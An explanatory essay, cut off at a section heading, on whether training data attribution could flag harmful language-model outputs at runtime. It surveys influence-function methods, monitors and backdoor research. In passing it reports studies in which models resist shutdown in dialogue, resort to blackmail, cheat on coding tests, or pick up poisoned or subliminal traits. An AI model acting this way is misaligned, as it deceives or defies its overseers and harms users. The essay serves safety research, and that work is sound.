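# Can Training Data Attribution Serve as an Independent Runtime Check on Harmful Model Outputs?

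## What attribution measures and what a runtime check needs

Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples a model's output depends on. Researchers use them mainly to explain model behavior, find faulty or harmful training data, and choose better data for the next model. In principle, the same methods could run while a model is in use, and the operator could withhold an answer that appeared to depend heavily on, for example, bomb-making manuals in the training set. Most current safety filters classify the text of a prompt or answer without using information about the training data behind it, so an attribution check might catch harmful outputs that they miss.

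### Loss and gradients

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. It uses its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, to assign a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so a token with a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of about 4.6. The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

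Training lowers this loss in small steps. Developers take a batch of text and compute the gradient, the list of small parameter changes that would most quickly raise the model's loss on that text. They then move every parameter slightly in the opposite direction and repeat with the next batch. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. All those documents change the same parameters, and the finished model holds no record of which document caused which change.

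One can also compute the loss on text that the model wrote. For an answer to a prompt, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) counts only the answer's tokens. A low loss means that the model was likely to give that answer. The prompt and answer together are the query, and attribution looks for the training examples that lowered the query's loss.

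### Counterfactual influence

The cleanest definition of influence compares two models, one trained on all the data and the other on the same data with one example, z, removed. The difference between their losses on the query q is the counterfactual influence of z on q. Researchers call this procedure leave-one-out retraining. Example z made the output more likely if the loss is higher without it, and less likely if the loss is lower.

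Nobody can do this for a large model, because it takes a full training run for every example, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. For the OLMo model that would mean 3.2 billion runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore took over a shortcut from robust statistics. Suppose that z counted for very slightly less in the average training loss. Calculus gives the resulting shift in the trained parameters without any new training, and removing z from a set of n examples amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n. The result is the influence function:

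I(z, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on the training example and g_q is the gradient of the loss on the query, both computed at the trained model's parameters. Each is a column of numbers with one entry per parameter. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss. It is a square table showing how fast each entry of that loss's gradient changes as each parameter changes. H⁻¹ is its inverse. The superscript T turns the column g_q into a row, so the product is a single number.

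The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient g_z describes the pull of z on the parameters. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ gives the direction and relative size of the parameter shift that would follow if z were given less weight and the model were refit. Multiplying by g_q converts that shift into a change in the query's loss, and dividing by n gives the estimated effect of removing z entirely. The formula includes the curvature H because the other examples limit how far the parameters move. Removing z shifts the parameters much less in directions where the loss curves steeply than in directions where it is flat.

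With this sign, a positive score means that z supported the output and a negative score means that z opposed it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign. Koh and Liang, like Zhu and Cangelosi, put a minus sign in front because they measure the effect of giving z more weight. A safety check needs to distinguish support from opposition. For example, a training conversation in which an assistant refuses to explain how to make a weapon should score negatively on an answer that explains it. A check that used only the size of the scores would mistake the refusal for a source of that answer.

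A model with two parameters, a and b, is small enough to work through by hand. It predicts a times the first input plus b times the second, and its loss on an example is half the squared error. It has three training points, A, B and C, and the best fit to them is a = 1 and b = 1. The gradient for each point is the model's error (prediction minus target) times the inputs. H has 2/3 on its diagonal and 1/3 off it, so H⁻¹ has 2 on the diagonal and −1 off it. The query has inputs (1, 0) and target 4. The model predicts 1, so the error is −3, the loss is 4.5 and g_q is (−3, 0). Then g_qᵀ H⁻¹ is (−6, 3), and its dot product with each training gradient gives that point's influence score.

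| Point | Inputs | Target | Prediction | Gradient | Influence on the query | Estimated change in query loss on removal (influence ÷ 3) | Actual change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | +3 | +1 | +3.5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | (−1, −1) | +3 | +1 | +3.5 |

Point A opposes the query, since it has the same inputs and a target of 0. Point C supports it by pulling both parameters up. Point B also supports it, although its first input is zero and it seems unrelated to the query. B keeps b low, and because a and b must add up to about 3 to fit C, a must then be higher. Without B, the refitted model has b = 3 and a = 0, and the answer 4 becomes much less plausible.

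The estimates have the right signs but are too small, as expected when a single point makes up a third of the data. They can be more accurate with more data. Koh and Liang tested a simple classifier of handwritten digits trained on 55,000 images, and the predicted changes for the 500 most influential images closely matched those from real retraining. But the derivation assumes that the training loss is shaped like a bowl and that the parameters lie at its lowest point. Large neural networks satisfy neither condition. For them, according to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), the score describes how the trained model responds when an example gets more weight, and does not directly predict the result of retraining without it. Every practical method also approximates the Hessian, which would have 64 quintillion entries for an 8-billion-parameter model.

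These scores are additive, so one can score a training cluster, such as all documents on one topic or from one source, by summing the scores of its members. This is useful because influence on a typical output is spread thinly across many documents, as Anthropic found in its own language models. The sum can still mislead because, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, leave-one-out influence tends to miss effects that belong to a group as a whole. If a thousand documents all contain the same recipe, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

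### Cause, resemblance and harm

What caused an output, what it resembles and whether it is harmful are separate questions that are easy to confuse. In the toy example, a search for the training point most like the query would return A, which has the same inputs as the query but opposes it, and miss B, which supports it. Koh and Liang found the same thing in real digit images, where one training image of a 7 made the model less confident that a test image of a 7 was a 7.

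Language models show a similar gap. Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced factual answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and compared their gradient-based method with BM25, a standard keyword ranking. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, while the gradient method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer after one further training step on them. Many of these passages did not contain the fact but reinforced common names or the usual type of answer to that kind of question. The gap narrowed as models grew and trained on more text, so it may matter less for the largest models, although the experiment tested factual answers, not dangerous outputs. Similarity tracing means finding text that resembles an output, without claiming that the text caused it.

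Knowing what caused an output does not settle whether it is harmful. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) searched for the training passages that most influenced a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage they found came from a science-fiction novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The next described a man close to death in a desert. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the dialogue, and one was about bishops in colonial America. They could search only a fraction of the training text, so stronger sources may exist. Still, no sensible labelling of training data would mark the novel as dangerous, so a check that looked for dangerous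 sources would have let this output through.

A check could also make the opposite mistake, because sound advice on treating a poisoning may depend on the same toxicology texts as advice on how to poison someone. A case in *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a scalable gradient-based method, shows both the appeal of attribution and this difficulty. *LoRIF* searched the training data of OLMo-3-7B for examples that two gradient methods ranked first for many queries and that a similarity method did not retrieve. In one, the user wraps a request for a discriminatory monologue in a fictional frame, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies. That example is clearly undesirable in a training set, and similarity search missed it. But an example that ranks first for many queries is weak evidence about any one of them. *LoRIF* also looked specifically for such cases, so the result shows that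 they exist but not how common they are.

### What a runtime check must deliver

Operators already run classifier-based monitors, which are models trained on labelled examples to judge whether a prompt or an output is harmful. Llama Guard 3, for instance, labels a finished response safe or unsafe. Some monitors are activation probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its text. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes an open probe system that scores an answer as the model generates it.

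A runtime check has to produce a verdict on each output. Usually it computes a score, and if the score is above a threshold, the operator blocks the output or sends it to a person for review. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that the check fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate, so either rate means little without the other at the same threshold.

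Because harmful outputs are rare, the false positive rate tends to determine whether a check is usable. Suppose a service produces a million answers a day and 100 of them are harmful. A check with a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 harmful answers. It also flags 9,999 harmless ones, about 111 for every harmful answer it catches.

Delay also matters because chat services usually show an answer as the model writes it. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) observes that monitors that wait for the complete response are less suitable for such services. If a verdict comes a minute late, the operator can still investigate or suspend an account, but the user has already read the answer. For this reason, the benchmark that accompanies SingProbe tests whether a monitor stays silent while the text is harmless and reacts promptly once unsafe content appears.

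Influence scores alone meet none of these requirements. They are a list of numbers, one for each training example or cluster, and someone still has to decide which clusters count as dangerous, how to combine the numbers and where to set the threshold.

### Existing systems

As of early December 2026, no publicly documented system in use relies on training data attribution to raise alarms about live outputs. Several products come close. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI offers alongside its own models, searches the full training data for verbatim matches with an answer. On 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, it took 4.46 seconds per answer. It shows users the matching documents but does not assess harm, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes. *Training data attribution*, a page of Seekr's product documentation, describes a service for deployed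 fine-tuned models that marks training examples as having high, medium or low influence on a response. The service's stated purposes are debugging, auditing and improving datasets.

The company Guide Labs uses the term attribution for similarity tracing. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a panel in the company's chat platform that shows the training passages most similar to each piece of an answer. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs traced outputs it already knew to be harmful, such as instructions for smoke bombs, to similar passages among 11 billion pieces of training text. It also cut the share of test prompts that drew a harmful response from 80% to 29%, but it did so by changing the concepts active inside the model, without using the traces. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys runtime provenance checks for AI agents, which follow web pages,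 stored memories and tool results through a single run and do not involve training data.

The closest existing research is *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu et al., 2026), which trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, including one of harmful questions and answers and one that tests hazardous knowledge. Each dataset had its own tag, and the models learned to add the right tag to an answer when a debugging prefix came before the prompt. On held-out prompts, their tags were correct about 96% of the time. A developer could also put a dataset's tag before a prompt to make the model refuse nearly all requests of the kind found in that dataset and almost no others.

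This is close to a runtime check by source, but the tag is a learned guess. Mo and colleagues scored it by whether it named the right dataset, not by retraining without that dataset. A separate classifier with one billion parameters did slightly better, at about 98%, so most of the signal was probably in the text, where any monitor could use it. Some of the signal may not have been in the text, because when the researchers converted two of the datasets to multiple choice with single-letter answers, the models' own tags stayed accurate while the external methods' accuracy fell sharply.

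Most work on attribution has aims other than runtime checking. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* starts from a harmful behaviour researchers have already seen, finds the training examples behind it and removes them before retraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the field should judge attribution methods by how much they improve decisions about pretraining data, and that their distinctive use is explanation.

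### The argument for a runtime check

No working system exists to measure, so we have to assess the proposal through its assumptions. The argument for it has six premises.

1. Dependence: harmful outputs depend on identifiable training clusters.
2. Accuracy: attribution methods can estimate that dependence accurately.
3. Discrimination: the estimates separate harmful outputs from harmless ones.
4. Speed: an operator can compute the estimates in time to act on them.
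5. Robustness: the estimates survive attempts at evasion.
6. Independence: the errors of the attribution check are independent of the errors of existing monitors.

If all six conditions hold, attribution could flag dangerous outputs in live use and catch some that other monitors miss. The conditions can fail separately. Accuracy fails if the formula doesn't identify a cluster that an output depends on. Discrimination can fail even when the formula identifies the right cluster, because thousands of harmless answers may depend on it too.

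The failures also differ in their consequences. If attribution is too slow, it can still be used for investigations after the fact, as at Goodfire. If it isn't robust, it might catch careless users and accidental failures but not a determined attacker. If it isn't independent, it would mostly duplicate the results of monitors that operators already have, at additional expense. A failure of dependence would do the most damage, because even a perfect method would have no dangerous source to find.

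## Whether harmful outputs depend on identifiable training data

The first premise, dependence, could fail because a model may learn the same thing from so many documents that none of them matters individually.

### Redundant and interacting documents

Suppose two training documents state the same fact, and either one is enough for the model to learn it. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 if it was trained on at least one of them, and 0.01 if trained on neither.

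| Training data | Probability of the answer | Loss on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both documents | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| First document only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second document only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 4.6 |

Removing either document alone doesn't change the loss, so each has a leave-one-out influence of zero. Removing both raises the loss by 4.5, but their individual scores sum to zero. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when several causes are each sufficient for it. Influence functions have the same problem, because once the model predicts both documents well, their gradients are small, and so are their scores.

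Training documents can also have an effect only in combination. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) on examples of cheating on coding tests, each with a prompt that openly asked for a solution that passes the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as the original model. When the researchers mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only a fifth of the data was poisoned, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 16%. Their explanation is that the task and the cheating prompt always occur together in the poisoned data, so nothing there links the bad behaviour to the prompt in particular until the clean examples provide a contrast.

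In this case harmless data helped cause the harm, and a perfect attribution method would have to identify it as a cause. If the rate is also 7% with the clean examples alone, as one would expect, removing either group or both lowers it by 9 percentage points. Adding the two groups' scores would therefore count the same effect twice.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, avoids both errors in the total. It averages each document's contribution over every order in which the documents could join the training set. Each of the two redundant documents gets a score of 2.25. But two documents that work only together would also get 2.25 each, so the score doesn't show whether removing one document would have no effect, as with the redundant pair, or the full effect, as with the pair that works only together. The calculation also needs trained models for many subsets of the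 data, which rules it out for large language models.

Redundancy in the training data is a strong reason to score clusters of documents instead of single documents, but the result then depends heavily on how the clusters are chosen. A dangerous recipe might appear on a forum, in a textbook and in an online encyclopedia. If each cluster is one source, every cluster has zero influence on an answer that repeats the recipe. If the cluster is all text containing the recipe, its influence is large. A cluster of all chemistry text would also have a large influence on that answer, but it would have a large influence on a student's homework answer too. The whole training set influences every output, so scoring it would not identify the data behind any particular one. The premise therefore needs a cluster wide enough to include all the interchangeable copies and narrow enough that someone could sensibly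 label it dangerous.

### Attribution decay in image models

The most thorough experiments on this problem use image generators. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) introduced a way to remove training data from a model exactly, without retraining. They published an extended study in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. Their generators are diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Dai and Gifford train an ensemble, usually of 22 networks, on different but overlapping slices of the data and average the networks' outputs at each step. To see what the ensemble would have produced without a certain training image, they switch off every network whose slice contained that image and generate again from the same starting noise.

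The slices have to overlap so that switching off certain networks removes one image and no others. With four networks, for example, one can assign each of six images to a different pair of networks. Switching off networks 1 and 2 then removes only the image assigned to that pair, because each of the other five still has at least one network left. With 22 networks there are 705,432 different sets of 11, so 22 training runs are enough to test the removal of that many images one at a time.

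The result is exact in that the remaining networks have no trace of the removed image. It differs from retraining because switching off half the ensemble also reduces the contribution of many other images, which should, if anything, exaggerate the effect of a removal. Dai and Gifford also checked the method against real retraining on small datasets. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) reports that the journal study used 1,282 separately trained models for this check.

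For each generated image, Dai and Gifford measured the counterfactual radius, the largest change that any single removal produced. The radius is large if at least one training image mattered and zero if none did. MIT reports that the journal study covered 24 ensembles and training sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images, and that the radius shrank as the training set grew, following a power law. This pattern, which the researchers call attribution decay, persisted when they held the removed fraction of the data constant, when they used text prompts, and when they measured image similarity in four different ways.

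How many outputs are unattributable depends on how small a change counts as no change. In the preprint, Dai and Gifford found that 14 of 3,731 images had a radius of exactly zero. Those images came from a model of handwritten digits that used only black or white pixels, so small changes inside the model could leave the image the same. In ordinary images, some pixel nearly always changes slightly, and Dai and Gifford say the threshold for "nearly unattributable" depends on the use. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reported that "most" images from models with large training sets are unattributable, which can only be true with a threshold above zero.

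Removing all of an artist's work at once also had less effect as the training set grew. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for the image-licensing trade, describes two cases from the journal study. In a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing everything by the painter Robert Campin substantially changed an image that resembled one of the training paintings. In a model trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything by Thomas Jones left a similar test image essentially unchanged. The effect of removing every photograph of one person shrank in the same way.

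These experiments remove one source at a time, so redundancy in the data could entirely explain their results. According to Kaptur, Dai and Gifford conjecture that the features behind an output occur many times in a large dataset, and that removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute. Dai and Gifford's tests with larger sources support this explanation. When they treated all images of one digit, or of one type of clothing, as a single source, removing it generally made the model produce fewer images of that class. The outputs therefore depended on whole classes of training images rather than on individual ones.

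MIT notes that it is still unknown whether language models show the same decay. There are reasons to expect it. Web text repeats facts and phrases at least as much as image collections repeat subjects. Anthropic's finding that influence on typical outputs is spread thinly across many documents is consistent with this. Text is also made of discrete tokens, like the black-and-white digits, so a small shift in probabilities can leave the wording of an answer unchanged. A loss-based score would still register that shift, though it might be tiny.

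The largest training set in the experiments was also thousands of times smaller than those of commercial image generators. Decay should not apply to rare text that a model has memorised. Kaptur reports that commercial image generators still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs, and a language model that recites an unusual document clearly depends on that document.

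### Estimating the effect of a whole cluster

If the right unit is a cluster, one can try to estimate the effect of removing it directly instead of summing scores for its members. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) does this for image generators by unlearning, a short round of extra training meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The method prepares one unlearned copy of the model for each cluster in advance. To attribute an image, it calculates a lower bound on the logarithm of the image's probability under the original model and under each copy. A cluster gets a high score if removing it makes the image much less likely.

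The researchers compared unlearning each cluster with retraining the model without it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the two methods agreed on the most influential class for 72.7% of 2,048 generated images. Choosing the class that looked most similar agreed with retraining for 66.2%. Unlearning took about two hours, and retraining took about 208. On a harder test with 16 artistic styles in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, unlearning agreed with retraining 45.6% of the time and similarity did so 33.8% of the time. Random guessing would have agreed about 6% of the time.

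This is good evidence that group effects are measurable, but weaker evidence for the first premise. Agreement on the top cluster shows only that the method ranks clusters fairly well, and some cluster always ranks first even if none matters much. In the style experiment, both the unlearned and the retrained models started from a version of Stable Diffusion already trained on a huge collection of images, so the experiment measured dependence only on the fine-tuning data.

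A more exact approach is to build the language model so that particular data affect only a removable part of it. FlexOlmo, a design from the Allen Institute for AI, trains separate expert modules on separate datasets alongside a fixed public model, and an operator can leave out any of the experts. Gradient routing blocks parts of the gradient during training so that selected data change only a chosen region of the network, which developers can later delete. FlexOlmo is mainly intended to give control over data, and gradient routing to remove unwanted abilities, but the same structure would suit a runtime check. After the model wrote an answer, the operator could compute the loss on that answer with and without the module. The difference would be the module's influence on the answer, with no gradients or Hessian to approximate.

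The difference is exact only if the data had no effect outside the module. An expert trained alongside a fixed model can meet that condition if no other expert learned from the same data. Gradient routing generally cannot meet it fully, because the rest of the network trains while the chosen region is active and adapts to what that region does. In both designs, developers must also choose the clusters before training, and redundancy remains a problem. If the public part of the model had learned dangerous chemistry from ordinary textbooks, the measurement could correctly show that the module for dangerous chemistry had no influence on an answer, even though the answer was just as dangerous.

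### Planted backdoors and widely taught knowledge

Harmful outputs depend most clearly on identifiable training data in the case of a backdoor, where an attacker plants examples that make the model misbehave whenever a trigger appears. The misbehaviour does not exist elsewhere in the data, so it has to come from the planted examples, and there may be few of them. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that a small absolute number of poisoned samples can compromise a model, whatever their share of the training data. The planted examples may be redundant, so a single one can have an influence near zero, but removing all of them should remove the backdoor.

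Even here, the cluster is identifiable only in principle, because the operator does not know which examples an attacker planted. Clarke and colleagues' experiment also complicates identification, because a backdoor can depend on clean examples as well as poisoned ones. Removing the poisoned examples would still prevent the backdoor.

Dangerous knowledge that appears in many textbooks is close to the opposite case. An explanation of how a toxin works may draw on hundreds of texts, none of them necessary. The output then doesn't depend on any single book, and probably not on any single publisher, but it can still depend on the texts about that topic as a whole. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier work in which developers effectively reduced dangerous capabilities by using classifiers to filter the pretraining data, the large body of general text on which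 a model first trains. If removing a broad category of text takes away an ability, the ability depended on that category.

But the filter removes the material for all the model's answers at once, whereas a runtime check would have to judge a single answer by its dependence on that material, and many harmless answers depend on it too. An operator could try to label only the text that teaches the dangerous steps, but the same steps may follow from general principles combined with common laboratory methods, which come from sources nobody would label dangerous.

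### Harm supplied in the prompt

A model can also produce harmful text without having learned its content during training. A user might paste in instructions for making a weapon and ask for a translation, or an AI agent might retrieve a web page containing such instructions and include the details in a summary. The harmful content then comes from the prompt, and the training data contributes only general skills such as translating and summarising.

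The counterfactual influence of a group of training documents is how much the loss on an output would rise if the model were retrained without them. A model retrained without any documents about weapons may predict a few technical terms less accurately, but it can still copy or translate a weapons passage supplied in the prompt. The loss on the answer barely rises, so the weapons cluster scores close to zero. The clusters with high scores would be parallel texts in two languages or examples of following instructions, which also support millions of harmless translations.

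When a harmful answer draws on a passage pasted into the prompt, it does not depend on identifiable training data, so better attribution would not help. An operator could instead measure how much the answer depends on the passage by comparing the model's loss on the answer with and without it. Provenance checks for agents target this kind of source. This case matters more as models work with search engines and private files, because a larger share of what they write then comes from outside the training set.

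Many dangerous answers draw on both the training data and the prompt. A user may supply half a procedure and ask the model to correct a step, so that the correction depends on what the model learned and the rest on the prompt. Token-by-token attribution scores could in principle separate these parts, but the learned part may be ordinary chemistry that is dangerous only as a step in the user's procedure.

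### Traits from ordinary-looking data

Some harmful outputs come from a general tendency in the model rather than from knowledge of a subject. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, produced it by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. Retraining without the financial examples reduced this to zero.

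So the premise holds here, even though a misaligned answer about another subject may not resemble financial advice. The same experiment also shows how redundant the bad examples were. When the researchers removed 6,000 documents at random, about half of them financial, the rate fell only to 13.94%. Removing the first half of the bad data therefore lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points, and removing the second half lowered it by another 14. The comparison is imperfect because random removal also halved the harmless data, but no method that assigns each example a fixed share of the blame could reproduce these unequal drops.

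Rosser and Lee got a very different result for habits that models acquire in ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, on about 25,000 examples. For each of seven behaviours, including a liberal lean and a tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid, they ranked the examples by several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model tell users that their feelings are valid any less often.

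Poor attribution methods could explain that result, but two further tests suggest that they are not the only cause. Training only on coding problems produced every behaviour except refusal, though some were weaker. Removing the bold markers from the training documents did not reduce the share of answers that used bold. Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that the model had already learned a set of assistant-like characters in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings one of them out. If so, the behaviours depend on that earlier training data, which the experiment never removed.

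Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Removing the examples that scored highest for refusal reduced refusals, and adding such examples to the coding-only training restored them. This is useful for developers who want to know where a safety behaviour comes from, but less useful for a runtime check. A harmful answer appears when refusal fails, and knowing which examples oppose that answer does not identify any data that support it.

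*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides more direct evidence on harmful traits. In distillation, developers train a student model on a teacher model's answers, and the student can inherit the teacher's bad habits along with its skills. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from different teachers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student tended to resort to blackmail in a contrived test and to doubt that the year was 2026. With the answers from OLMo's original training data, it showed neither tendency.

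They then looked for the prompts responsible. For blackmail, they picked out the 540 prompts on which either set of answers involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened for date confusion with the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date. Engels and Nanda say that when the prompts are dropped, neighbouring behaviour leaks in to fill the gap.

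Leave-one-out influence measures the effect of dropping the prompts, and by that measure even the whole group of 540 has almost no influence on the blackmail. By a measure based on replacing the prompts, the same group is decisive. Both results are correct because they measure different effects, but a check that used leave-one-out influence, the standard definition, would flag nothing. Google DeepMind's post similarly concludes that attribution in general suits behaviour that needs a few particular examples, and is a poor fit where any sufficiently large subset of the data would have produced the same result.

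The data responsible for a model's trait sometimes do not show that trait. In experiments on what Anthropic and its collaborators call subliminal learning, a student model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher model that preferred owls. The effect occurred only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Draganov and colleagues have since shown that sentiments can pass between different model families through data that do not overtly mention the subject of the sentiment.

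In *GhostBusters*, posted in November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the poisoned and clean datasets from that work to test whether the source can be recovered. They say that simple attribution methods can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that the task becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. Their method, GradDiff, still identified the planted trait without human labels. This is encouraging for the premise, but the trait was planted throughout a dataset, and the study had a clean version for comparison, which an operator judging a single answer would rarely have.

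Student models don't always inherit their teacher's traits, either. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy found that political censorship could pass from teacher to student, along with blackmail and negative emotion. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found no transfer of censorship when they trained models for financial reasoning on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that censored sensitive questions about China far more than matched questions. Their students' censorship stayed at the level of the American base model. CTGT, the company that published the study, has an interest in the result because it also released a finance model from this line of work, but the different subject matter could also explain the disagreement.

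Inherited traits can be traced at most to a very broad cluster of training data, such as everything a particular teacher model wrote. Developers can usually identify that cluster from their own records. But if a student model is trained mainly on one teacher's answers, nearly everything it writes depends on them, so high influence from that cluster would not distinguish a blackmail threat from a harmless answer.

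## How accurate and stable influence estimates are

The second premise is that influence estimates are accurate enough to find the cluster of training examples that a harmful output depends on, if an identifiable one exists. Each practical method replaces the Hessian in the influence formula with something easier to compute, and the substitute affects both what the scores mean and how reliable they are.

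### Approximating the curvature

Apart from its size, the Hessian is hard to use because training rarely ends at a minimum, so the loss may curve downwards in some directions and be almost flat in others. Inverting the Hessian can then produce scores that are enormous or have the wrong sign. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual remedy, which is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix and add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The Gauss-Newton matrix treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and never has negative curvature. If the curvature in a direction is 0.001, its inverse is 1,000, but damping of 0.1 reduces that to about 10. Damping keeps nearly flat directions from dominating the scores, but the scores then depend on a constant that the researcher has to choose.

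Gradient similarity, or GradSim, needs the least compute because it ignores curvature and just takes the dot product of the two gradients. In the toy model with training points A, B and C, the influence formula gave scores of −6, +3 and +3, while gradient similarity gives −3, 0 and +3. It gets the signs of A and C right but misses B's influence, since B supports the query only through its interaction with the other points.

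TrackStar, the gradient method that Chang and colleagues compared with keyword search, estimates curvature from the gradients. It first compresses each gradient by random projection, which turns billions of numbers into a much shorter list while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. It then computes an autocorrelation matrix, which holds the average product of every pair of entries in the compressed gradients, and treats directions in which gradients tend to be large as steep. In the toy model this matrix equals the Hessian because the model's error on every training point has size 1. When the errors differ, examples with large errors get more weight in the autocorrelation matrix than in the Hessian. TrackStar also scales all gradients to the same length so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate every ranking.

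K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the fact that each layer multiplies incoming activations by a table of weights. The gradient for one weight is therefore the activation coming in times the gradient at the output that the weight feeds. K-FAC ignores curvature between layers. Within a layer, it computes one table of average products for pairs of activations and another for pairs of output gradients, then combines the two. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full curvature table would have 256 trillion entries. K-FAC's two tables have 32 million together, and inverting each one separately gives the inverse of the combination.

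This shortcut is exact only if the activations and the output gradients vary independently. Suppose that for one weight, the squared activation is 1 and the squared output gradient is 9 on half of the examples, and they are 9 and 1 on the other half. The weight's squared gradient is the product of the two, which is always 9, but K-FAC multiplies their averages, 5 and 5, and gets 25. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that more data cannot remove this kind of error. EK-FAC, the version that Grosse and colleagues used on Anthropic's models, reduces the error by measuring the average squared gradient along each direction that K-FAC finds. This gives the correct 9 in the example, but the directions themselves can still be wrong.

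Kreer and colleagues estimate influence without using the Hessian. They move the parameters randomly around their trained values and repeatedly record the model's loss on the query and on the training examples. A training example supports the query if its loss and the query's loss tend to rise and fall together.

### Differentiating through training

The methods above can work from the finished model, and most assume that the parameters would settle at a new minimum after an example is removed. Real training may stop long before that. Suppose the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is 0.1 and the model trains for 100 more steps. The parameters would cover almost the whole distance to the new minimum in a direction with a curvature of 1, but only about 10% of it in a direction with a curvature of 0.01. The influence formula uses the full distance in both cases.

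Unrolling avoids this error by differentiating through the training run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains that this reduces the influence of low-curvature directions. Unrolling can also account for changes in the learning rate and for when an example appeared in training. The practical version, SOURCE, divides the run into segments. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), it assumes that the curvature and gradients within each segment have constant statistics and are independent of each other.

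*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to each training example's weight. It starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the end of training and works backwards one training step at a time. At each step, it reloads the model's state and the batch of examples, computes how a slight change in each example's weight would have changed the query's loss through that step, and converts the query's gradient into the gradient for the state one step earlier. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions over all the steps.

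MAGIC requires repeating the training run exactly, with the same starting parameters and data order. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the examples' weights cause only small changes in their influence. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training can be enough to make them smooth, but MAGIC cannot then attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

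### The linear datamodeling score

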